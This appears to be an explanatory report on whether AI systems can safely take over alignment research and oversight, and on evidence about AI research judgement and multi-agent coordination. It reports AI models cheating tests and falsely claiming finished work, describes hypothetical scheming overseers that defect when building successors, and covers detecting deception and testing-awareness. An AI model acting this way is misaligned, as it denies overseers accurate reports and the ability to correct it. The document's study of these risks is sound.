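People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process behind it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because respected professors wrote it. Developers can study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from one task to another. For example, they might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they cannot mark. They can also look inside the system for signs of deception.

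Carlsmith is most optimistic about experimental research, because further experiments can expose its mistakes. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments to find out which methods of evaluation work. People would then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research, which addresses questions, such as what makes AI systems deceptive, that no quick experiment can settle. He does not think people need to step aside once they have an alignment MVP. They could keep evaluating its work and intervene when they find a problem.

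In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss a more complete handover, in which AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, manage risks from outside the company and make the strategic decisions. Thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies might work for months at perhaps fifty times human speed, mostly without human help.

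Redwood Research therefore wants the first systems in charge to have roughly the judgement of the best human safety researchers and the conduct of fairly virtuous ones. They must be competent on questions where they get little or no feedback, such as when to advance capabilities and when to spend more time on safety. They must be broadly aligned, meaning they faithfully pursue people's interests even on enormous, open-ended tasks that nobody can check well. They must accept correction and shutdown through official channels. They should also avoid motivated reasoning and be well calibrated, so that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

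Greenblatt and Stastny want a record of tests to support a handover. Developers could test a system on projects in alignment research, or on comparable projects in fields that people understand better. They could also ask it to reproduce unpublished research, so that it cannot have learned the answer in training. If the systems were going to work alone for months at fifty times human speed, a trial one fifth as long could still cover several years of human work.

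Current systems fall short on honesty. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates on ordinary tasks are probably much lower, but a research project may also turn out to be impossible, and an overseer that hides this is of little use.

With these conditions filled in, the argument for stepwise handover has four premises:

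1. People can establish that an early AI system is not scheming and that it does good research on tasks they can evaluate.
2. With its help, they can evaluate a slightly more capable system well enough to trust it.
3. The systems they trust correct more errors than they pass on to their successors.
4. People have the time and resources to do this properly at every step.

Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume the first half of premise 1, because they treat scheming as a separate problem. They also assume away other problems that would make tests badly misleading, such as systems that behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. Their proposal is therefore most useful as an account of what would remain to be done once these problems were solved.

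### The case that people cannot verify the decisive step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for years that people cannot leave alignment to AI systems because they would not recognise a correct answer. Experts disagree about which proposals for aligning a superintelligence could work. If a company trains a system to write proposals that its experts approve of, some may be right, but a plausible wrong proposal would earn the same approval. Whereas a test flight reveals a bad aeroplane design, people might not discover that a superintelligence was badly designed until it was too powerful for them to correct.

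Yudkowsky and MIRI also expect very capable systems to deceive people. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, reach a similar conclusion without assuming deception. They imagine a series of AI systems in which Agent N and human researchers study whether Agent N+1 is safe. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

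The assessment depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

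People make mistakes in such judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent that designs a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the system being tested. Reviewers would have to check far more research than people produce today, some of which might rest on arguments that no human can follow.

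Research can also mislead even when every paper is sound. Suppose people start with even odds on whether a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result three times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model would have produced the same ten results as an honest one. The odds against scheming are then only about 20 to 1, and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change them.

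The argument that people cannot verify the decisive step has three premises:

1. Before they hand over oversight, people have to judge how a system will behave where they cannot check it.
2. Human judgement about this is unreliable, and AI systems that learn from human approval can learn to satisfy that judgement without being right.
3. A wrong judgement can put a misaligned system in charge, after which people may have no chance to correct it.

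People could therefore be confident in a handover and still be badly wrong. Not every handover would necessarily fail, since a system could be trustworthy even if nobody could know it, but critics think nobody should rely on that possibility.

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety stated that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule would keep people involved in every round of self-improvement, but it does not specify what they would have to understand. A manager who signs whatever an AI overseer recommends has given explicit approval. Bodkin and colleagues, whose proposed audits would test whether staff understand their own projects, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. By that standard, the rule would prevent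 a full handover, but under a looser interpretation a company could comply while relying on AI for every judgement.

### Does checking stay easier than doing?

In some kinds of research, such as code optimisation, checking is clearly easier. Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Most experimental science requires more interpretation, but scientists have a good record of settling disagreements through new experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of settling disagreements. Philosophers, for example, often agree on which papers are good but have disagreed about the answers for centuries.

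Alignment research includes all three kinds. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts it with capabilities research, which people can ultimately measure by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity. To assess whether a system is aligned, they have only their own fallible judgement. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

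Supporters of stepwise handover accept part of this. Redwood Research thinks the main difficulty of testing is that, in some fields, people would need many months or even years to check a project involving several years' worth of work, because they would need nearly as much context as the people who did it. Leike's original assumption fails for such projects.

AI help may let people check more, but it has limits. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AI systems divided the task into small parts and debated every point in front of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the parts would still require difficult judgement, such as deciding how much people can learn about a strong model from an experiment on a weak one. Someone would also have to combine the answers, and existing methods do not handle shared assumptions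 like the one behind the ten papers.

Where nobody can check a system's behaviour, supporters can try to predict it. Redwood Research suggests training systems under supervision of varying quality and measuring how well each behaves on tasks harder than its training tasks. If the quality of supervision makes little difference, there is some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues object that somebody still has to measure good behaviour, and that a system that learns to predict the results of today's honesty tests learns about honesty only as far as those tests measure it.

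Experiments can make some progress on this disagreement. Researchers can withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. These physicists stand in for people supervising work they do not understand, and string theorists already know the right answer. Success would strengthen the case for handing over similar scientific work to AI. It would be weaker evidence for handing over strategy or alignment, where no specialists know the answer.

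Deliberate deception makes the prediction harder. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer considers a system that does every six-month task safely but plans to defect once it is responsible for creating its successor. Clymer replies that developers might be able to detect such a plan in the system's thoughts, which he thinks is easier than making safety carry over to vastly different situations. If he is right, the case for small steps depends heavily on detecting deception, because a long record of good work cannot rule it out.

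Checking work stays easier than doing it across much of AI research, which supports handing a lot of that work to AI systems. One exception is judging whether the next overseer is safe, and the handover depends on that judgement. Critics are right that no existing method lets people verify directly that an overseer is safe. Indirect evidence could still make its safety seem much more or less likely, so critics go too far if they conclude that people can learn nothing about it.

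### Does the first trusted system have to be perfect?

If every handover had to go perfectly, a long enough series of them would almost certainly fail. Even ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

Redwood Research thinks the first system only has to be good enough. It hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting range in which AI systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. People could fill some gaps at first, for example by keeping the strategic decisions while AI systems did everything else. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. They also say it is unclear how easy it is to get into the basin, or whether it exists.

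A small model makes the hope more precise. Let *e* be the share of safety judgements that an AI overseer gets wrong. Suppose that each new generation corrects a fraction *c* of the errors it inherits and adds new errors equal to a share *n* of all judgements. Then

*e*(next generation) = (1 − *c*) × *e* + *n*

and over many generations *e* settles at *n*/*c*. If the first overseer is wrong 10% of the time, each successor corrects half of the inherited errors, and each adds one percentage point of new ones, the error rate falls to 6%, then 4%, and eventually to 2%. If each successor corrects only 5% of the inherited errors, the rate climbs towards 20%. In both cases the first system is equally imperfect. What matters in the long run is how well each generation finds the mistakes of the one before.

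Critics worry about the errors for which *c* is close to zero. A successor that learned from the same data and relies on the same theory may never notice that the theory is wrong. A scheming overseer would have no reason to correct the error that put it in charge. Science usually recovers from shared mistakes because evidence eventually contradicts them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. But an alignment theory that fails its first real test after a handover could cause a catastrophe.

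The process may still recover if the first overseer is slow or mediocre at choosing experiments. But the overseer must not be scheming, and it must be able to notice the errors that would lead it to approve a scheming successor. This standard is lower than perfection, but people would have trouble telling whether a system had met it.

Redwood Research proposes lowering the risk by handing over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable systems are harder to check and more likely to be scheming. They would also save little time, because preparing a safe handover takes people at least a few months, whether the systems then work 20 or 500 times as fast as people. The plan is sensible, but it depends on companies not building much stronger systems while they prepare.

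### Can anyone refuse to delegate?

Redwood Research argues that as AI systems improve, a company that refuses to rely on them will find it harder to compete. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, handing over nine of the ten human days made the work about four times as fast. Suppose a cautious company is six months ahead, measured at its own pace, when a rival hands over that much. The rival closes the gap by three months every month and catches up in two months. In practice, a shortage of computers would slow the rival down, so the lead would last longer.

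Nobody has measured how strong this pressure would be during an intelligence explosion. It is a reason to expect delegation, but not evidence that delegation is safe. Greenblatt and Stastny think handing over to systems just capable enough may be the best strategy left if there is truly no time, but they describe it as hugely risky and would much rather have more time.

Carlsmith also favours restraint, although he doubts that the world would accept a long global pause. More time would help even if automated alignment research succeeds, because doing that work during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous. He discusses using a pause to develop whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer and so produce fast researchers with human values. He would not count on either the pause or the technology. But he points out that if automated research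 produced clear evidence that advanced systems were dangerous, governments and companies would have a stronger reason to stop.

A company can more easily refuse to hand over oversight if its rivals refuse too. According to Bodkin and colleagues, proposals made in 2026 include checkpoints that depend on a model's capabilities, limits on computing power for capabilities research, and a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A shared delay would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and give people more time to study each model before relying on it. No company would lose its place by waiting, provided the others could verify that it waited. The argument from competition does not settle whether companies and governments could refuse together, which is a political question.

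Companies can also delegate only part of the work. Redwood Research describes partial deference, in which people rely fully on AI for some tasks and keep control of others.

### What limits on delegation could look like

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that people who delegate decisions about AI to AI systems could borrow some rules from American administrative law when deciding which tasks to hand over and on what terms. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does about subjects such as air pollution, and courts that know even less must review the agencies' decisions. An agency may also drift from its purpose, for example because the industry it regulates gains influence over it.

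One rule requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. "Make our models better" would be a poor instruction for an AI manager, because almost any decision fits it. A better one would be "Divide this month's testing budget to find the failures most likely to cause serious harm," because a reviewer could judge the decision against it. Congress must also be especially explicit when it delegates power over questions of great importance. Caputo suggests that for matters such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, people should design the rules themselves or closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that do. The decision to let a new model train its successor seems to belong in the same group.

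Agencies also have to give reasons and consider the whole record of evidence. A court that cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still see whether the agency ignored a study that contradicted its conclusion. The agency must give its real reasons and may not invent better ones afterwards. An AI overseer could be required to file its reasons before a training run begins, together with the strongest evidence against going ahead, and reviewers could compare those reasons with its logs. The public can comment on many agency rules before they take effect, and Caputo would require AI systems to consider and answer human comments too.

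In his example of how the parts could fit together, an AI system could research and propose the risk level at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. Another system could allocate the company's red-teaming effort, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it would have to explain its choices and get human approval for very large changes.

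In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. A similar rule would stop an AI overseer from deciding disputes about the limits of its own authority. People could enforce the rule even if they understood little of the research.

### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Caputo acknowledges that administrative law does not fit AI in many respects, but he does not discuss them. One concerns shared understanding. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that human delegation relies on things people never write down. An official has learned the norms of her profession, and a manager can ask whether she sees why a rule matters and correct her if she does not. An AI agent may answer the same question perfectly, but that does not guarantee that its behaviour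 will match.

Baum and colleagues would therefore write down the rules, values and limits before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person. Afterwards people would inspect what it did and revise the instructions. This could fail if people leave out something important, if the agent misreads or ignores the instructions, or if the people inspecting its work miss the problem. Agencies fail in these ways too, but people have much more experience of how officials misread rules than of how AI agents do.

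The duty to give reasons is also weaker protection if the AI system has learned which reasons satisfy its reviewers. Caputo hopes that tools for reading a system's internal workings will make AI decisions easier to verify than those of human agencies, since nobody can inspect an official's brain. These tools might help if they can show that the system's stated reasons are its real ones. Otherwise, reviewers at a hearing could favor the most persuasive system.

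Courts have help finding flaws in a rule, because companies and campaign groups that dislike it hire their own experts to attack it. An AI overseer may have no such independent opponents if the only experts able to follow its work are similar AI systems.

The greatest difference between delegating to an agency and delegating to an AI overseer is how easily mistakes can be corrected. A court can strike down an agency's bad rule years later, when the agency is still subject to the same laws and about as powerful as before. An AI overseer that approves a bad successor may have handed its job to a system that no longer accepts correction, and AI systems working at fifty times human speed would do fifty years of work during a year-long court case. Administrative law is therefore a better guide to delegating a testing budget, which people can take back a month later, than to delegating the choice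 of the next overseer.

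## How well AI systems choose research projects

Dividing up a testing budget is one kind of project selection, and AI companies have been slow to let AI systems do it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading companies, which saw no sign that any of the companies let agents decide its research agenda or budget. The companies may be holding back because agents choose badly, or because nobody can yet show otherwise.

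### Why good choices are hard to teach and to measure

A model that is learning to program gets feedback within minutes. It writes code, the tests pass or fail, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The results of choosing a research direction come much later, and they also depend on luck and hundreds of other decisions. If a team picks one of ten projects and it succeeds, the team knows the project was worth doing, but not whether it was the best of the ten.

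Success also depends on what other people value, since researchers may ignore a correct result they don't need and build a new field on a rough idea they find useful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to train a model to judge which research ideas will have more impact, then uses those judgments as the reward for training another model to propose ideas. The judging model improved with more data and greater size, and it also worked on later years and unfamiliar fields. This is good evidence that a model can learn what researchers tend to value. But citations also reward fashionable topics, and a high rating for potential impact does not show that an idea would have worked. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) still describes the field as lacking clear signals for teaching or evaluating taste.

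In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI systems improve themselves most where something reliable can check their answers, such as a program that verifies proofs, and least where they have to judge their own answers. Better checking would therefore help AI systems learn to choose projects, but Chen and colleagues argue that it would solve only part of the problem, because somebody also has to decide what is worth checking.

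### Picking a better next step

Anthropic looked for evidence of judgement in sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

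Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen poorly, so a score above 50% does not mean that Claude chooses better than they do in general. As a control, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The control suggests that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers, but it is not a fair measure of Claude's overall judgement either, because a strong move is hard to improve on.

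Taken together, the figures give a rough idea of how often researchers would have to go wrong before Claude came out ahead. If a share *p* of their decisions were detours and all the others were strong, Claude would win

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of the comparisons. This passes 50% only when *p* is above about 68%, and few researchers can be wrong that often. Many real decisions fall somewhere between a detour and a strong move, so the calculation is only an illustration.

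The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge had only the results of the researcher's own path, so it could identify the researcher's detour but had to guess whether Claude's suggestion would have worked. All these choices came up within investigations that a person had already decided were worth running.

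### Directing the work on a problem that people chose

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents made many more of the decisions. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had studied by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The agents had to find ways for the strong model to learn more from its weak teacher, and their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

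performance gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 cumulative hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran their own experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. They succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

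The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability. They put in far more hours than the two researchers and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which allowed them to fit their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that on other tasks the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The team tried only that method and may not have set it up well, so this is weak evidence that such research cannot help with large models, but it does show that a company cannot assume a high score on small models will carry over.

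People also picked the problem, largely because a single number could measure success, and wrote the scoring rule. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that people's only meaningful contribution was proposing research directions. The scoring rule also contributed, because without it the agents would not have known which of their ideas were working.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without one soon drifted towards similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Newer models may need less help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did no better when they started from ideas written by people.

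A model that codes well can look like a good judge of experiments because it gets more of them to work. To separate the two skills, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had each model design experiments and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent did all the programming. The study also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and no other AI help. Each attempt at a task could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. *TasteVal* expresses taste, or skill at judging experiments, as a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

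Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 over the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The newest models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems themselves and chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, advantages that few real decisions about what to work on have.

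### When the question is open

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become inaccurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate computing for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, which the researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed.

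The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They complained of badly motivated experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, little novelty and almost unreadable writing.

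Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The main problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the ambitious ones as soon as the results were disappointing. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that a model's internal workings contain no useful warning signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent working on personality traits had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods, but it settled on one after five hours because an early test looked promising.

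The agents were bad at judging when to stop and when to start again, which is part of choosing projects well. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to read its drafts. This reviewer noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never looked for a better approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues add that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge, since it saw only poor papers and might have rejected good ones too.

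GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the question about the alarm. It did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it spent nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

The study tested only two questions, which is a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Still, the reviewers' objections were specific, and the agents' own reviewer raised many of the same ones. The study gives convincing evidence of what these models did in 2026 but little evidence of how soon later models will do better.

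Kanke let agents choose the question as well. Six newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read seven recent papers about language processing, proposed five small experiments for each, and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. AI agents then attempted every experiment, so Kanke could see what the lower-ranked ones produced too. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

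The agents were less good at ranking their own proposals. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the agent had written down first. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44% were on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had drawn up from the paper alone. Human experts might have judged the experiments differently. Each experiment could also run for only 45 minutes, so the study cannot show how well agents would choose among year-long projects.

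*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human researchers went on to publish. The six models reached only about 18% of the human level at matching the research community's ideas. They often chose topics and methods that people were working on, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This doesn't seem to be mainly a sign of originality, because when experts reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst. Some great ideas look bad to experts at first, but it would be surprising if this explained most of the difference.

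### Who makes the decisions in practice

The developers of Atria Dawn, a language model for research and engineering, recorded how they and their agents shared decisions while building it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 people. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of those about methods and parameters. Agents had more influence over the options, which they proposed in 55.4% of decisions about methods but only 16.9% of those about goals. Most of their proposals were variations on a direction a researcher had already set.

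These figures show who made the decisions but don't measure who would have made better ones. A team that wanted people in charge would produce the same figures even if its agents had excellent judgment. The figures also rely on the participants' own accounts, and people may overstate their part in the decisions.

Meanwhile, each human instruction led to more AI work. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per prompt rose from 11.0 on 7 August 2026 to 28.5 on 4 September. An agent makes many small choices during a run, so people may be making a smaller share of all choices but still nearly all the important ones. A poor instruction also wastes more work than it used to. The developers warn that they now base each decision on more agent work than one person can inspect closely.

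### One more skill, or something missing?

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may simply acquire taste later than other skills, which is consistent with the gains on its next-step test and on TasteVal. Models could even have an advantage over people. A person builds intuition from the limited number of projects in one career, while *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model could learn from countless papers and notice patterns that people miss. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers some support for this, since it found that fairly small models trained on pairs of ideas with known results became better than leading general models at predicting which idea would do better. The general models may therefore be weaker partly because they have had too little training on such feedback.

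Others think more of the same training will not be enough. Researchers usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed, so a model trained on papers gets little of the experience that teaches people what to avoid. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every failure, and that developers could train later models on these logs. This would fix a shortage of data without changing how models learn.

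The Atria Dawn team describes a harder problem, which is that working on projects did not make the model itself a better researcher. When an agent got stuck, a researcher usually got it moving again by supplying missing context or working out what was wrong, and agents needed much the same help on later tasks. The researchers carried the lesson from one project to the next, while the agents' lessons stayed in a session or a set of notes. The team thinks a solution may require training models while they are in use, or fundamentally redesigning how they store what they learn. It does not regard foresight about research as a permanent human advantage.

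Each view seems right about part of the job. Models are clearly learning to choose experiments when someone gives them a problem and a quick way to measure success, and Opus 5.5 already does this better than most of the experts it faced. There is much less evidence that models are getting better at choosing the problem itself. None of these studies followed a research programme chosen by AI for long enough to see whether it succeeded. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, such as giving up too early and losing track of time, do not settle the matter either, because practice on longer projects might fix them. If newer models keep improving on tasks with a score but still make these mistakes on open questions, there will be a much stronger case that they are missing something.

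### Can many cheap experiments replace good choices?

Wen and colleagues question whether automated researchers need taste at all, since trying a wide enough variety of ideas might work just as well if only the final results matter. Their agents cost about $22 an hour, so the team could afford to try ideas that an experienced researcher would have dismissed.

The value of choosing research projects well depends on how much experiments cost. Suppose one idea in 50 works. A team that chooses at random needs 50 tests on average to find a good one, while a team that chooses well enough to raise the odds to one in ten needs only ten. Avoiding 40 tests saves $4,000 if each test costs $100, but $40 million if each costs $1 million.

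Testing everything also produces false winners. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work, and the test passes all 20 along with 5% of the others. The team ends up with 20 real improvements and 49 false ones. If the team had selected better ideas, so that 100 of the 1,000 worked, it would have 100 real improvements and 45 false ones. Repeating the tests would remove most false winners that passed by chance, but it uses more computing and does not help when the test has a flaw that agents can exploit.

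The agents that were given no starting directions settled on a few approaches, as Lambert would expect, even though they had plenty of chances to try others.

During an intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow much faster than the supply of computers. In Forethought's example, 900 times as much research labour shares the same computing power. Agents could then propose far more experiments than the company could run, so choosing among them would matter more. By Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier, a researcher with twice the taste gets the same result from half the computing time. In Forethought's formula, better taste acts like an increase in *C*, the computing power available for experiments. If labour and computing have equal weight (*α* = 0.5), a multiplier of 2.3 raises the total research input by about 50%.

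Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's probability of a runaway acceleration driven by improving taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. The substitution, which they call naive, assumes that the recent trend will continue and, more doubtfully, that skill on eight small tasks reflects skill at frontier research.

Small experiments can replace judgement only where their results still hold in large models. Anthropic's attempt to transfer a weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4 shows how easily results may fail to hold. A company can run thousands of small tests for every full-sized training run, so someone has to decide which of the successful ideas to include in the full-sized run. Humans and AIs have few past cases from which to learn to make that decision well.

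## How well AI systems organise the work of many others

Once a company has chosen its experiments, someone has to divide the work, stop people from doing the same thing twice and fit the results together. The effort this takes can grow much faster than the workforce. Among *n* workers there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, which makes 45 pairs for ten workers and 499,500 for 1,000. If each worker had to keep up with all the others, a large company would have time for little else.

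Companies avoid this with a hierarchy, in which each person mostly deals with one manager and a few reports. If every manager has ten reports, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, those 100 need ten managers, and those ten need a chief executive. These 111 managers reduce almost half a million possible connections to 1,110. But news may have to travel up three levels and down three to get from one worker to another. If each of those six steps keeps 90% of the useful detail, only about 53% arrives.

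### Why human companies have layers

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks's law has several causes. Newcomers don't know the project, so experienced people have to stop working on it to teach them. A larger team has more pairs of people who need to agree. Some work also can't be divided, because each step depends on the one before.

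In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a different reason for layers, which is that expert knowledge is expensive and a hierarchy saves experts' time for the problems that need it. If every problem takes a day to solve and ordinary workers know how to solve nine in ten, one expert can deal with the hard problems of ten workers. The company then doesn't have to teach all ten what the expert knows.

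Some of these reasons largely disappear when the workers are copies of one AI model. A new copy starts with everything the model knows and can read the project's records in minutes, so nobody has to stop work to teach it. Copies also have no careers to protect, which is one reason Mollick now thinks agents need less management than people. Garicano's reason weakens too, because an expert copy knows no more than a worker copy. But it could still apply to models of different sizes, since larger models cost more to run. A company might have a cheap model do the routine work and consult an expensive one about the rest, which would save computing power much as a human hierarchy saves training.

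Coordinating many agents is still difficult in other ways. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents that start out identical soon know different things. An agent has to compress hours of work into a message to share what it has learned, and the message may leave out a detail that another agent needs. Adding agents doesn't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Pieces of work can also conflict, whether humans or AI systems did them. If ten changes to a training method each help on their own, any of the 45 possible pairs might still do harm together, and testing those pairs takes computing power that other projects could use.

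### A ceiling on useful research effort

Two research teams that design the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would have, because anyone can use a design once it exists. Adding researchers therefore helps only while there is separate, useful work for them to do, whereas a car factory can double its output by doubling its workers and machines. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds a model around this limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), and argues that the standard models of an intelligence explosion leave it out.

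The exponent *λ* in Forethought's model allows for some waste when many researchers work in parallel. But in the model, each doubling of research effort still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. A company with enough researchers could therefore make progress as fast as it liked. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test an improvement, probably several times.

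He therefore caps useful research effort at the parallelisation ceiling:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and the parallelisation ceiling

Raw research input includes both labour and computing power. The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. His examples include Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. He thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers and equipment limited research more. That could change if AI makes research labour extremely plentiful.

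What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| How fast the ceiling rises | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The ceiling makes no difference, and the standard models' conclusion holds |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

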